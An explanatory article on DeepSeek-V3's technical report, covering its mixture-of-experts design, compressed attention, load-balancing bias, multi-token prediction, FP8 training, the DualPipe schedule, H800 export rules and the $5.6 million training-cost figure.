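# DeepSeek-V3: the December 2024 model and its technical report

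## What DeepSeek-V3 is

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 26 December 2024. DeepSeek put the model's parameters online for anyone to download. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company built and trained the model. DeepSeek reported that training used 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs and cost $5.576 million. The company has since released newer models, including the V4 series in April 2026. It developed several of them from V3, including R1, the reasoning model released in January 2025.

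Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023, 17 months before it released V3. The company was an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang had co-founded in 2015 and that paid for DeepSeek's research. Liang was already buying Nvidia chips in bulk by 2021, and he reportedly bought 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted their sale to China.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. V3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that start out random. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make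 that token more probable.

Like nearly all large language models, V3 is a transformer. It turns each token into a list of 7,168 numbers and passes that list through 61 layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. DeepSeek had redesigned both parts by the time of V2, released in May 2024, and kept those designs for V3. The biggest change was size. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek engineers, puts V2 at 236 billion parameters, of which it uses 21 billion for each token. V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. DeepSeek also added a new method of load balancing (keeping all parts of the feed-forward network about equally used), multi-token prediction (training the model to predict one token further ahead) and FP8, a fast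 but imprecise 8-bit arithmetic.

### Mixture of experts

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model can add parameters without a proportional increase in arithmetic. It replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many small ones, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. V3 does this in 58 of its 61 layers; the first three are dense. Each of the 58 has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 routed experts, eight of which process any given token.

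The choice of the eight, or routing, works by scores. Each routed expert has a learned vector with as many entries as the token's own vector *u*. The layer takes the dot product of the two vectors and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores (a small correction for load balancing enters here) and divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives weights *g* that add up to 1. The output of the layer is then

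*u* + *S*(*u*) + *g*₁*E*₁(*u*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*u*) + … + *g*₈*E*₈(*u*)

where *S* is the shared expert and *E*₁ to *E*₈ are the selected ones. Older designs used fewer and larger experts. With 256 small ones there are about 400 trillion possible sets of eight, which leaves the model a lot of room to specialise.

The two headline parameter counts follow from these dimensions. Each expert has three matrices. Two of them each turn the token's 7,168 numbers into 2,048; the expert combines their outputs, and the third matrix turns the result back into 7,168 numbers. Each expert therefore has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048, or about 44 million, parameters. Each of 58 layers has 257 experts, for a total of 14,906 experts and about 656 billion parameters. A token passes through nine experts per layer, or 522 in all, which together have about 23 billion parameters.

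| Part of the model | Total parameters | Active for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 656 billion | 23 billion |
| Attention, 61 layers | 11 billion | 11 billion |
| Everything else | about 3 billion | about 3 billion |
| Whole model | 671 billion | 37 billion |

Nearly all of V3's parameters are therefore in experts, most of which any given token does not use. Every token uses the attention parameters, so they make up a small share of the total but a large share of the parameters active for each token.

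V3 takes much less computation to train per token than dense models, though how much less depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues put the figure at about 250 billion operations per token for V3, against 2,448 billion for Meta's dense LLaMA 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. V3 needs a little over a third less than Alibaba's dense Qwen with 72 billion parameters, which takes 394 billion operations. V2 needed 155 billion, so V3 has nearly three times V2's parameters but uses about 1.6 times the computation.

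None of this saves memory. All 671 billion parameters have to be available because the next token may need any of them. That can be tolerable for a single user: Zhao and colleagues mention a server with one consumer GPU that costs about $10,000 in total and runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second. In training, each layer's experts are spread across 64 GPUs, and every token has to travel to its eight experts and back. A mixture-of-experts model therefore does less arithmetic but sends more data between chips, which made DeepSeek's choice of chip awkward.

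### Attention with a compressed record

V3's other inherited design, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when people use the model. In ordinary attention, each token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, converts the results into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. It does this in many parallel "heads", which can pick up different relations between words. V3 has 128 heads, and in each head the value and the content part of the key have 128 numbers each.

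The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software caches them instead of recomputing them. With V3's heads, ordinary attention would need to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. For long texts the cache becomes very large, and reading it from memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

Multi-head latent attention caches a compressed vector for each token instead of its full keys and values. One learned matrix compresses the token's 7,168 numbers to 512, and two more can expand those 512 into the keys and values of all 128 heads. The cache also holds a separate key of 64 numbers, shared by all heads, that encodes the token's position in the text. Each token therefore takes 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per layer, about 1/57 of the 32,768 needed for full keys and values.

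The record takes up 70,272 bytes per token across 61 layers, at two bytes per number, which matches the 70 KB that Zhao and colleagues report. At V3's maximum of 128,000 tokens, it takes up about 9 gigabytes, while ordinary attention would need more than 500.

The factor of 57 somewhat overstates V3's advantage, because its main open competitors used grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, rather than ordinary attention. LLaMA 3.1 405B needs 516 KB of cache per token and Qwen2.5 72B needs 328 KB, so V3's advantage over them was about sevenfold and fivefold, respectively. DeepSeek claims that the compressed design performs comparably to ordinary attention, relying on its earlier work on V2.

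### The stages of training

Pre-training came first and took up almost all of the computing time. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, most of them English and Chinese, with a larger share of mathematics and code than in V2's data and a wider range of other languages. In a tenth of the documents, it moved a passage from the middle to the end so that the model also learned to fill a gap using the text on both sides. The model read sequences of up to about 4,000 tokens. Once training reached its full batch size, the model read 15,360 sequences, or about 63 million tokens, between updates to its parameters. After a short warm-up, DeepSeek held the learning rate, which scales these updates, constant until the model had read 10 trillion tokens. It then reduced the rate to a tenth of that value over the next 4.3 trillion tokens, and to a thirtieth for the last 167 billion. This stage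 produced the base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer people.

DeepSeek next extended the context, the amount of text the model can process at once, in two rounds of 1,000 steps each. The first round used sequences of 32K tokens and the second used 128K. The method, YaRN, rescales the signal that marks a token's position, and DeepSeek applied it only to the 64-number key that carries this signal. Each round covered roughly 63 billion tokens, so making the context 32 times longer added less than one percent to the number of training tokens.

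Two more stages turned the base model into the chat model. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a reward system grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimization, grades several answers to the same question against one another.

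DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning through distillation, training V3 on outputs of a model from the company's R1 series, which works through problems at length and checks its own steps. The R1 model that DeepSeek published a month later started from V3's base model.

### The H800 and the export rules

DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 that Nvidia designed for China, according to Fortune (2023). The two chips have the same basic architecture, but Zhao and colleagues report that the H800 differs in two respects, both "for regulatory compliance". It is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for language models. Its NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same machine, also carries only 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 on the H100. The slower connection is a serious drawback for a model that keeps sending tokens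 from one GPU to another.

The reduction makes sense given the export rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if its connections to other chips reached 600 gigabytes per second and its processing performance reached 4,800. Both conditions had to be met. Processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits per operation, so 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second are enough. The agency reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement was close to a ban. But Nvidia could sell China a chip with fast arithmetic and slower links without this licence, because the chip met only one condition.

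A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap. It announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a press release of 17 October 2023, that it was dropping "interconnect bandwidth" from the test. Under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a chip is restricted if its performance reaches 4,800, or if its performance is lower but high enough relative to the chip's area. The agency explained that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Nvidia (2023) listed the H800 among the affected products in a securities filing on the day of the announcement.

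The new rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the US government told Nvidia that the restrictions applied immediately to the H800 and four of its other products, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. Until then, 14 months before V3's release, the performance rules allowed Nvidia to sell H800s to China. DeepSeek's account of its hardware is thus compatible with lawful purchases, although the rules don't show when or from whom it bought its 2,048 chips. The export rules do seem to have limited the number. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they designed could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand.

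### Three kinds of evidence

DeepSeek's claims about V3 rest on evidence of three kinds: controlled experiments, accounts of the training run and tests of the finished model.

Ablations are controlled experiments that compare the same model trained with and without one feature. They are the best way to find out whether the feature helps, but DeepSeek could not afford to run them exhaustively at V3's full size. According to Zhao and colleagues, the team tested each technique on small models, tuned it a little at large scale, and then combined all the techniques in a single full training run. Results from the smaller models may therefore not fully carry over to V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

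The evidence about the full training run is DeepSeek's own account of the hardware, the GPU-hours and how smoothly training went. This account covers the actual model at full size, but outsiders cannot inspect the company's records, and there was no second run for comparison.

Tests compare the finished V3 model with its competitors. Anyone with enough hardware can download the parameters and rerun the tests on V3. A high score shows that V3's design and training worked as a whole, but not how much each technique contributed.

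## Controlled experiments on expert balancing, two-token prediction and 8-bit training

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* supports the model's expert-balancing method, multi-token prediction and FP8 training with ablations on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, close to the sizes of V2-Lite and V2.

### Balancing the experts with a bias

Without load balancing, a layer tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts train on more data and improve, so the layer sends them still more tokens, while the others learn little. The GPUs that hold the underused experts also sit idle.

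The usual remedy was to add an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use of the experts, to the main loss, which measures prediction error. Training adjusts the same parameters to reduce both, so a strong penalty makes the model's predictions worse.

V3 balances the load mainly by adjusting how experts are selected rather than by changing the loss. Each routed expert has a bias, which starts at zero. The layer adds the bias to the expert's score and selects the eight experts with the highest sums. It calculates the weights *g* from the original scores, so the bias affects which experts process a token but not how much each one contributes. After every training step, the software counts how many tokens each expert received across the whole batch. It lowers an expert's bias by 0.001 if the expert received more than an equal share and raises it by 0.001 if the expert received less.

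Suppose two experts compete for the last of a token's eight places, and both have a bias of zero. The first has a score of 0.600 and is overused; the second has 0.595 and is underused. Each step lowers the first expert's bias by 0.001 and raises the second's by the same amount. After three steps, the sums of score and bias are 0.597 and 0.598, so the token goes to the second expert, whose weight still depends on its original score of 0.595. DeepSeek adjusted the biases in this way for the first 14.3 trillion tokens and froze them for the last 500 billion.

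DeepSeek tested the bias at two model sizes, one with 15.7 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 228.7 billion parameters trained on 578 billion tokens. At each size, the baseline used only auxiliary losses to balance the experts, and the other version used only the bias. The bias improved nine of the ten reported measures at the smaller size and eight at the larger. At the larger size, it raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 40.2 to 46.3, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5. The score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

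The bias may help because it balances the experts' load over a whole batch, rather than because it is a bias. The older kind of auxiliary loss penalises imbalance within each sequence, so it pushes the model to use all the experts about equally on a page of computer code, even if some of them are much better at code. The bias balances load only across a batch of thousands of sequences, which lets experts specialise. DeepSeek found more specialisation in its 16B model with the bias. It then tried an auxiliary loss that also works across the batch. On models with 1 billion parameters, the loss on held-out text was 2.258 with the sequence-wise penalty and 2.253 with either the bias or the batch-wise penalty. On models with 3 billion parameters, it was 2.085 with the sequence-wise penalty and 2.080 with either batch-wise method. The experiments therefore support balancing over a whole batch,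 but they don't show that a bias does this better than a penalty.

V3 also keeps a very small sequence-wise penalty, despite the name "auxiliary-loss-free" for its method:

0.0001 × (*f*₁*P*₁ + *f*₂*P*₂ + … + *f*₂₅₆*P*₂₅₆)

*f* is how many times a sequence's tokens selected the expert, divided by an equal share, and *P* is the expert's average share of the tokens' scores. The sum in brackets is 1 if the experts are used perfectly evenly, and 32 if the same eight experts take every token and all of the score. The penalty can therefore reach about 0.003, far below a prediction loss of around 2. DeepSeek included it only to prevent extreme imbalance within a sequence.

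### Later research on the bias

DeepSeek justified the rule by experiment, and *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) explains it in theory. The paper treats routing as an assignment problem, in which experts are chosen for every token to make the total score as high as possible while giving every expert the same number of tokens. The biases push the solution toward equal loads, since lowering a crowded expert's bias makes it less likely to be chosen. Solving the problem exactly for every layer and batch would take too long, so the rule makes one quick correction to the biases per training step.

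Han and Zhong prove that, if the scores stay fixed, these corrections move tokens from overused to underused experts and keep nearly equal loads nearly equal. They also prove a result for scores that vary at random, but it assumes that the corrections shrink over time, whereas V3's stayed at 0.001 until DeepSeek turned them off. Both results assume that the biases do not affect the scores. In a real training run, the router that computes the scores keeps learning, so the biases have to keep adjusting to its changes.

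They can take a long time to do so, as experiments in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) show. An optimizer turns the gradient (the direction in which each parameter should change to reduce the loss) into an update. V3 used the AdamW optimizer, while many open models of 2026 use Muon. Hernanz trained small models with each, using V3's bias and step size. With Muon, the first mixture-of-experts layer soon gave the same experts higher scores than the rest for every token, by 0.64 or more. The difference between two biases can grow by at most 0.002 per step, so a margin of 0.8 takes at least 400 steps to cancel. Meanwhile, the busiest expert received on average four to seven times its fair share of tokens, compared with about 1.1 times with AdamW.

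These models had at most 108 million active parameters, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large ones. But AdamW has not always prevented the problem at scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters that Nvidia trained using AdamW, the bias and a balance loss. The busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received 4.8 times its fair share early in training and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens. In the median layer, the ratio stayed near 1.2. Nvidia noticed the imbalance while investigating a later breakdown in training, and considers it a correlate of instability rather than a proven cause.

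Other developers have changed the rule. According to Hernanz, Kimi K3's developers calculate the biases from the distribution of scores in the previous batch, because fixed steps adapt slowly or oscillate. The experts collapsed in early runs of another model, Trinity Large. Its developers then made six changes at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

DeepSeek kept both the step of 0.001 and the penalty of 0.0001 for its next generation, as it reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). During V4's training, the loss repeatedly jumped, and DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which routing seemed to make worse. It responded by capping values inside the experts. When the loss jumped, it also rolled training back a little and, for a while, chose experts using slightly older parameters than it used for the rest of the computation. DeepSeek says it has no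 full theoretical explanation for why either measure works. V4 also has experts in its first three layers, which were dense in V3, but there a fixed rule assigns each token to experts according to the token's number in the vocabulary.

### Predicting a second token

Multi-token prediction changes what the model learns from each position in a text. At "capital" in the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", an ordinary language model learns to predict "of". V3 adds a module that learns to predict "France" from the same position.

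The module works as follows:

1. It takes the vector that the main model produced for "capital" and the vocabulary vector for the true next token, "of". The training text is known, so the software can supply "of" whatever the main model predicted.
2. It joins the two vectors into one of 14,336 numbers, and a learned matrix reduces these to 7,168.
3. One additional transformer layer processes the result.
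4. The main model's own output head, the matrix that turns vectors into probabilities for tokens, gives the probabilities for the second token.

The loss for the second token is the same as for the first: the negative logarithm of the probability that the module gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. The total is

*L* = *L*(next token) + λ × *L*(second token)

Leaving out the balancing penalty, the training loss is the usual next-token loss plus λ times the loss for predicting the token after that. DeepSeek set λ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and to 0.1 for the rest. The gradient of the second term also updates the main model. DeepSeek suggests that this gives the model more to learn from each text and may encourage it to plan ahead, but did not test these explanations separately.

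DeepSeek removed the module before testing, so both versions needed the same compute to run. The table gives the results next to those for balancing. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, here from a collection called the Pile, and lower is better. MATH consists of competition problems.

| Test | Bias, 15.7B | Bias, 228.7B | Second token, 15.7B | Second token, 228.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
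| Bits per byte | 0.727 → 0.724 | 0.656 → 0.652 | 0.729 → 0.729 | 0.658 → 0.657 |
| MMLU | 51.0 → 51.8 | 68.3 → 67.2 | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |
| GSM8K | 27.1 → 29.6 | 70.7 → 74.5 | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| MATH | 10.9 → 11.1 | 37.2 → 39.6 | 10.7 → 12.6 | 38.6 → 39.8 |
| HumanEval | 22.0 → 22.6 | 40.2 → 46.3 | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |

The gain on HumanEval was large at both sizes, while the prediction of ordinary text hardly changed. Perhaps training on the second token helps with programming and mathematics in a way that an average over all text doesn't capture. The comparison also slightly favors the technique, because both versions trained on the same number of tokens but the one with the module did extra computation for each of them.

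The module can also speed up text generation, and this benefit is easier to measure. The module predicts the token after next, and in its next pass the main model processes the new token and the predicted one together, checking whether it would have produced the same prediction. If so, that pass yields two tokens instead of one. If not, the software discards the prediction. This wastes little time, because during generation the GPUs spend more time reading parameters from memory than calculating. DeepSeek reports that the main model accepts 85 to 90 percent of the predictions and that generation is 1.8 times as fast. This speed-up is consistent with the acceptance rate, which would give an average of 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per pass, because making the predictions takes some time. Zhao and colleagues later reported an acceptance rate of 80 to 90 percent in practical use, with the same speed-up,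 and noted that the method slightly reduces the total number of tokens a busy system can produce. DeepSeek kept the technique unchanged in V4.

### Training in 8 bits

GPUs spend most of a training run multiplying matrices. The H800 can in theory do this twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and FP8 numbers need half the memory. But an 8-bit format can represent at most 256 values. V3 uses the E4M3 format, which has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent (the scale of the number) and three for the digits. Its largest value is 448 and its smallest above zero is about 0.002. Between 32 and 64, it can represent only multiples of 4.

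Quantization fits a group of numbers to this range by multiplying them by a common scale, so that the largest becomes 448, and then rounding. The software stores the scale and divides by it later. Because the largest number sets the scale for its whole group, a single outlier can make small numbers round to zero. Suppose a matrix contains one entry of 448 and many of around 0.0005. With one scale for the entire matrix, the scale is 1 and every 0.0005 rounds to zero. If some of the small entries instead have their own group, whose largest member is 0.00448, the scale is 100,000 and 0.0005 becomes 50, which rounds to 48 in FP8. Dividing by the scale gives 0.00048, an error of 4 percent instead of 100.

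DeepSeek therefore used small groups. It split activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, into 1 × 128 tiles, each holding 128 numbers from one token. A token's 7,168 numbers make 56 tiles, and an outlier can reduce precision only within its own tile. DeepSeek split the model's parameters into 128 × 128 blocks.

Besides the error from rounding the inputs, FP8 training loses precision in adding up products. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many small products, often thousands, and the H800's tensor cores, which compute these sums, keep only about 14 bits of the running total in FP8 mode. As the total grows, the last digits of each new product are lost. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek found errors of up to nearly 2 percent. It therefore moves the partial sum to the GPU's general-purpose units after every 128 products and adds the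 partial sums there in 32 bits. The groups that share a scale are also 128 numbers long, so those units can apply the scales at the same time. DeepSeek found that 128 was the shortest interval that improved accuracy substantially without slowing the computation much.

DeepSeek kept the token embeddings, output head, routing scores, normalization steps and core attention computation in BF16 or 32 bits rather than FP8. It also kept a 32-bit master copy of all parameters, because an update is often far smaller than the gap between neighbouring FP8 values and rounding would erase it.

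To measure how much FP8 training reduces accuracy, DeepSeek trained two models twice each, once in FP8 and once in BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and was trained on roughly 0.9 trillion. At both sizes, the FP8 and BF16 losses differed by less than 0.25 percent, which DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training.

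Training runs forwards and then backwards through the layers, and the software has to regroup the tiled numbers for the backward pass. Square blocks would avoid this. DeepSeek tried 128 × 128 blocks for the activation gradients, the signals that travel backwards through the layers, on a 16B model trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling. DeepSeek hypothesizes that these gradients differ greatly in size from token to token. A block uses one scale for 128 tokens, so a few tokens with large gradients can cause the smaller values of the others to be lost.

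### From 8 bits to 4

According to Zhao and colleagues, no open large model had been trained in FP8 before V3. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can apply scales to small groups in hardware, so part of DeepSeek's workaround is specific to the H800 generation. Developers have since moved to 4-bit formats. DeepSeek rounds V4's routed experts to 4 bits during the last stages of training so the model adapts to the rounding. On current hardware, this saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

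Nvidia goes further and uses its 4-bit format, NVFP4, throughout pre-training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a stable run of 25 trillion tokens, and Nvidia trained the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion. Like DeepSeek, Nvidia scales numbers in groups and keeps the sensitive parts in higher precision, including the attention projections, the multi-token prediction layers and the last 16 of 108 layers.

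Nvidia also compared 4-bit and BF16 training at full size, which DeepSeek did not do for its 8-bit training. After 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, Nvidia copied Nemotron 3 Ultra, switched the copy to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The copies' loss differed from the 4-bit model's by less than 0.4 percent on average. This test is indirect, because the copies had already trained in 4 bits for trillions of tokens.

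Nemotron 3 Ultra's training still diverged twice. The first divergence, at around 8 trillion tokens, happened because Nvidia had started adding up the output head's gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits to save time, not because of the 4-bit format. Nvidia had given multi-token prediction a small weight, so its contribution was too small to register in BF16. The loss for the more distant tokens began to jump, and the main loss followed. Nvidia fixed this by going back to an earlier copy of the model and to 32 bits. The second divergence came at around 16 trillion tokens, and switching to BF16 did not help. Nvidia got past it by lowering the learning rate early, but never found the cause.

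### Noise and scale

DeepSeek reports one result for each version of a model and no error bars, so readers have to judge which differences are too large to be luck. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, the bias helped the larger model solve ten more problems and the smaller model one more. Multi-token prediction added fifteen at the larger size and ten at the smaller, which makes its benefit more convincing.

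Both sets of ablations include a baseline with 15.7 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the two baselines differ by 1.7 points on GSM8K. Their settings may not have been identical, but a gain of a point or two on a single test is clearly weak evidence of improvement.

DeepSeek is also slightly inconsistent about what counts as noise. When FP8 does slightly worse than BF16, it attributes differences in loss of up to 0.25 percent to randomness. But it treats the 0.22 percent advantage of batch-wise over sequence-wise balancing (a loss of 2.253 against 2.258) as real. It may well be, since the same gap appeared in the models with 3 billion parameters, but repeated runs with different random seeds would have shown whether it was.

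All the ablations used models much smaller than V3. The larger ones trained on only 540 billion to about 900 billion tokens, or 4 to 6 percent of V3's training data. Nemotron 3 Ultra first diverged after about 8 trillion tokens, so an experiment as short as these would have ended before the divergence.

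## The training run on 2,048 H800 GPUs and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek trained V3 on 256 machines with eight GPUs each. It split the model's 61 layers into 16 stages on different GPUs, which passed work from one stage to the next (pipeline parallelism). Each layer's routed experts were spread across 64 GPUs in eight machines, four experts to a GPU, so most of the experts that a token needed were on other machines. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, sending tokens to their experts and back took about as long as the computation, so GPUs that waited for each transfer would have been idle about half the time.

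### Sending tokens to other machines

NVLink connects each GPU to the other seven in its machine and delivers about 160 gigabytes per second in practice. (The H800's official 400 gigabytes per second counts both directions.) InfiniBand connects the GPU to other machines at only 50 gigabytes per second.

A rough calculation suggests that the transfers take about as long as the computation. A GPU sends out a token's 7,168 numbers in 8 bits and gets the results back in 16 bits, a total of about 21.5 kilobytes for each machine it contacts. Exchanging this data with four machines takes 1.7 microseconds over InfiniBand. The forward computation for one token in one layer is about 1.2 billion operations, which takes an H800 between one and three microseconds, depending on how close the software gets to the chip's top speed.

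DeepSeek limited each token to four machines, because its eight experts could otherwise be on eight different ones. The layer adds up the two highest expert scores on each machine, keeps the four machines with the highest sums, and chooses the eight experts from them. InfiniBand carries one copy of the token to each machine, and NVLink passes it on to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. Because NVLink is 3.2 times as fast, it can deliver an average of 3.2 copies inside a machine in the time that one copy takes to arrive. V3 could therefore have used up to 13 experts per token (4 × 3.2) without communication taking longer. Zhao and colleagues write that the team checked how this restriction affects accuracy, but they give no figures.

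Directing this traffic also takes computing power. The H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them for forwarding tokens and adding up the experts' results. DeepSeek later released its communication software, and Nvidia tested it on H100s. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that reserving 20 units makes matrix multiplication roughly 20 percent less efficient. DeepSeek's engineers have asked chip makers to build separate hardware for this communication work.

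### DualPipe

Pipelines have a second source of idle time. The last stage can't start until the first piece of work has passed through the other 15, and the first stage waits for gradients to come back. Developers split each batch into micro-batches so that all stages can work at once, but gaps remain at the beginning and end of every training step.

DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, deals with both the gaps and the communication. It splits a chunk, the work that one stage does on one micro-batch, into four parts:

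1. attention;
2. dispatch, which sends the tokens to their experts;
3. the experts' computation;
4. combine, which brings the results back.

Attention and the experts use the GPU's processors, while dispatch and combine use the network. DualPipe pairs the forward chunk of one micro-batch with the backward chunk of another. Neither micro-batch needs the other's results, so the GPU can compute for one while sending tokens for the other, and then switch.

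The backward computation also has two parts. One computes the gradients for a stage's inputs, which the previous stage needs before it can continue. The other computes the gradients for the stage's parameters, which are not needed until the end of the step, so the software can schedule this work when a GPU would otherwise be idle.

To get enough pairs, DualPipe feeds micro-batches in from both ends of the pipeline. The first group of GPUs holds the first stage for micro-batches travelling in one direction and the last stage for those travelling in the other. Every stage therefore exists twice. This was feasible because DeepSeek spreads the experts so widely that the second copy adds only about 1.7 billion parameters to each GPU on average. This also puts the token embeddings and the output head on the same GPUs, so the main model and the multi-token prediction module can share them.

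DeepSeek compares DualPipe's idle time with that of two older schedules. 1F1B alternates forward and backward chunks, and ZB1P also fills gaps by computing parameter gradients. In the formulas below, *p* is the number of stages, *F* is the time for a forward chunk, *B* is the time for a full backward chunk, *W* is the part of *B* spent on parameter gradients, and *F&B* is the time for an overlapped pair. The last column assumes 16 stages, *F* = 1, *B* = 2, *W* = 1 and *F&B* = 3.

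| Schedule | Idle time per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (*p* − 1)(*F* + *B*) | 15 × 3 = 45 |
| ZB1P | (*p* − 1)(*F* + *B* − 2*W*) | 15 × 1 = 15 |
| DualPipe | (*p*/2 − 1)(*F&B* + *B* − 3*W*) | 7 × 2 = 14 |

With *F&B* set to 3, DualPipe is far better than 1F1B but barely better than ZB1P. That value assumes that a paired forward and backward chunk take as long together as they would one after the other, but DualPipe's main advantage is that it shortens *F&B*. If communication takes as long as computation and the overlap hides all of it, the pair takes about half as long.

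Zhao and colleagues reported that a step in V3's training took 19.9 seconds. The GPUs spent 14.0 seconds alternating forward and backward work, which lets communication overlap with computation, and were idle for 2.1. They spent another 3.6 seconds on forward or backward work alone, with no other computation to hide its communication. *DisagMoE* (2026), which tests a rival method against DualPipe, identifies the same weakness in DualPipe, which leaves large communication delays exposed at the beginning and end of a step.

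### Tests of DualPipe by others

The timings don't show how much slower training would have been without DualPipe, and DeepSeek published no ablation of it. DeepSeek did release the code and recordings of GPU activity in late February 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *DualPipe Explained*).

In *DualPipe could be better without the Dual*, Qi, Wan and colleagues at Sea AI Lab (2025) found that the second copy of the parameters was unnecessary. They point out that the schedule consists of two mirrored halves, in which the first and last GPUs hold the same stages and do the same work. Their version cuts the model into twice as many stages and gives every GPU one early and one late stage, so micro-batches travel down the line of GPUs and back in a V shape. With 16 GPUs in the line and the values above, idle time is 15 units instead of 14. Traffic between stages doubles, but it is small compared with the traffic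 to and from experts. DeepSeek adopted the idea as DualPipeV.

Outsiders have measured only modest speed-ups so far, in tests on small models. The University of Washington's *Introducing Piper* (2026) presents a system for programming such schedules and uses it to test DualPipeV. On a model with 1 billion parameters, DualPipeV was 13 percent faster than 1F1B. In TorchTitan, another training system, the gain was only 3 percent, probably because the software launched some of the work in sequence instead of in parallel. On a 9-billion-parameter model, DualPipeV was 10 percent faster than an improved version of 1F1B in the same system and 6 percent faster than Nvidia's version.

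Nvidia tested V3 itself on H100s and found that transfers to and from experts took 30 to 40 percent of each step, even with DeepSeek's fast communication software. Overlapping the forward and backward passes reduced this to under 5 percent. Nvidia added the overlap to ordinary 1F1B, without feeding the pipeline from both ends, and found this faster than DualPipeV in some configurations. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports hiding 95 percent of communication with another schedule on Huawei's Ascend chips. So there is good evidence that overlapping the two passes helps, but little that it requires DualPipe's schedule.

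### The cost

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total cost depends on the price per GPU-hour as much as on the number of hours, and at $3 the same run would cost $8.4 million. Context extension covered less than one percent of the tokens but took more than 4 percent of the GPU-hours, because attention requires much more computation on long texts.

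The pre-training figure is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports for training on one trillion tokens. It may therefore be an estimate from the training speed rather than a total from the cluster's logs. If so, it would exclude time lost to broken hardware and restarts. However, DeepSeek says it never had to roll training back to an earlier copy of the model, which would have meant training on the same tokens twice.

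DeepSeek states that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". For its published ablations of the bias, multi-token prediction and FP8, it trained six models of about 230 billion parameters each, on a combined total of roughly 4 trillion tokens. If these models needed as much computation per token as V2, which is about the same size, training them took about a sixth as much computation as V3's pre-training. At the same efficiency, that would add roughly $900,000, not counting any unpublished experiments.

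### Checking the GPU-hours

Training takes about six operations per active parameter and token: a multiplication and an addition in the forward pass, and twice as many in the backward pass. For V3, that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The training computation, spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each GPU. The H800's theoretical maximum in BF16 is about 990 trillion, so the GPUs would have had to run at roughly 35 percent of that speed, which is plausible.

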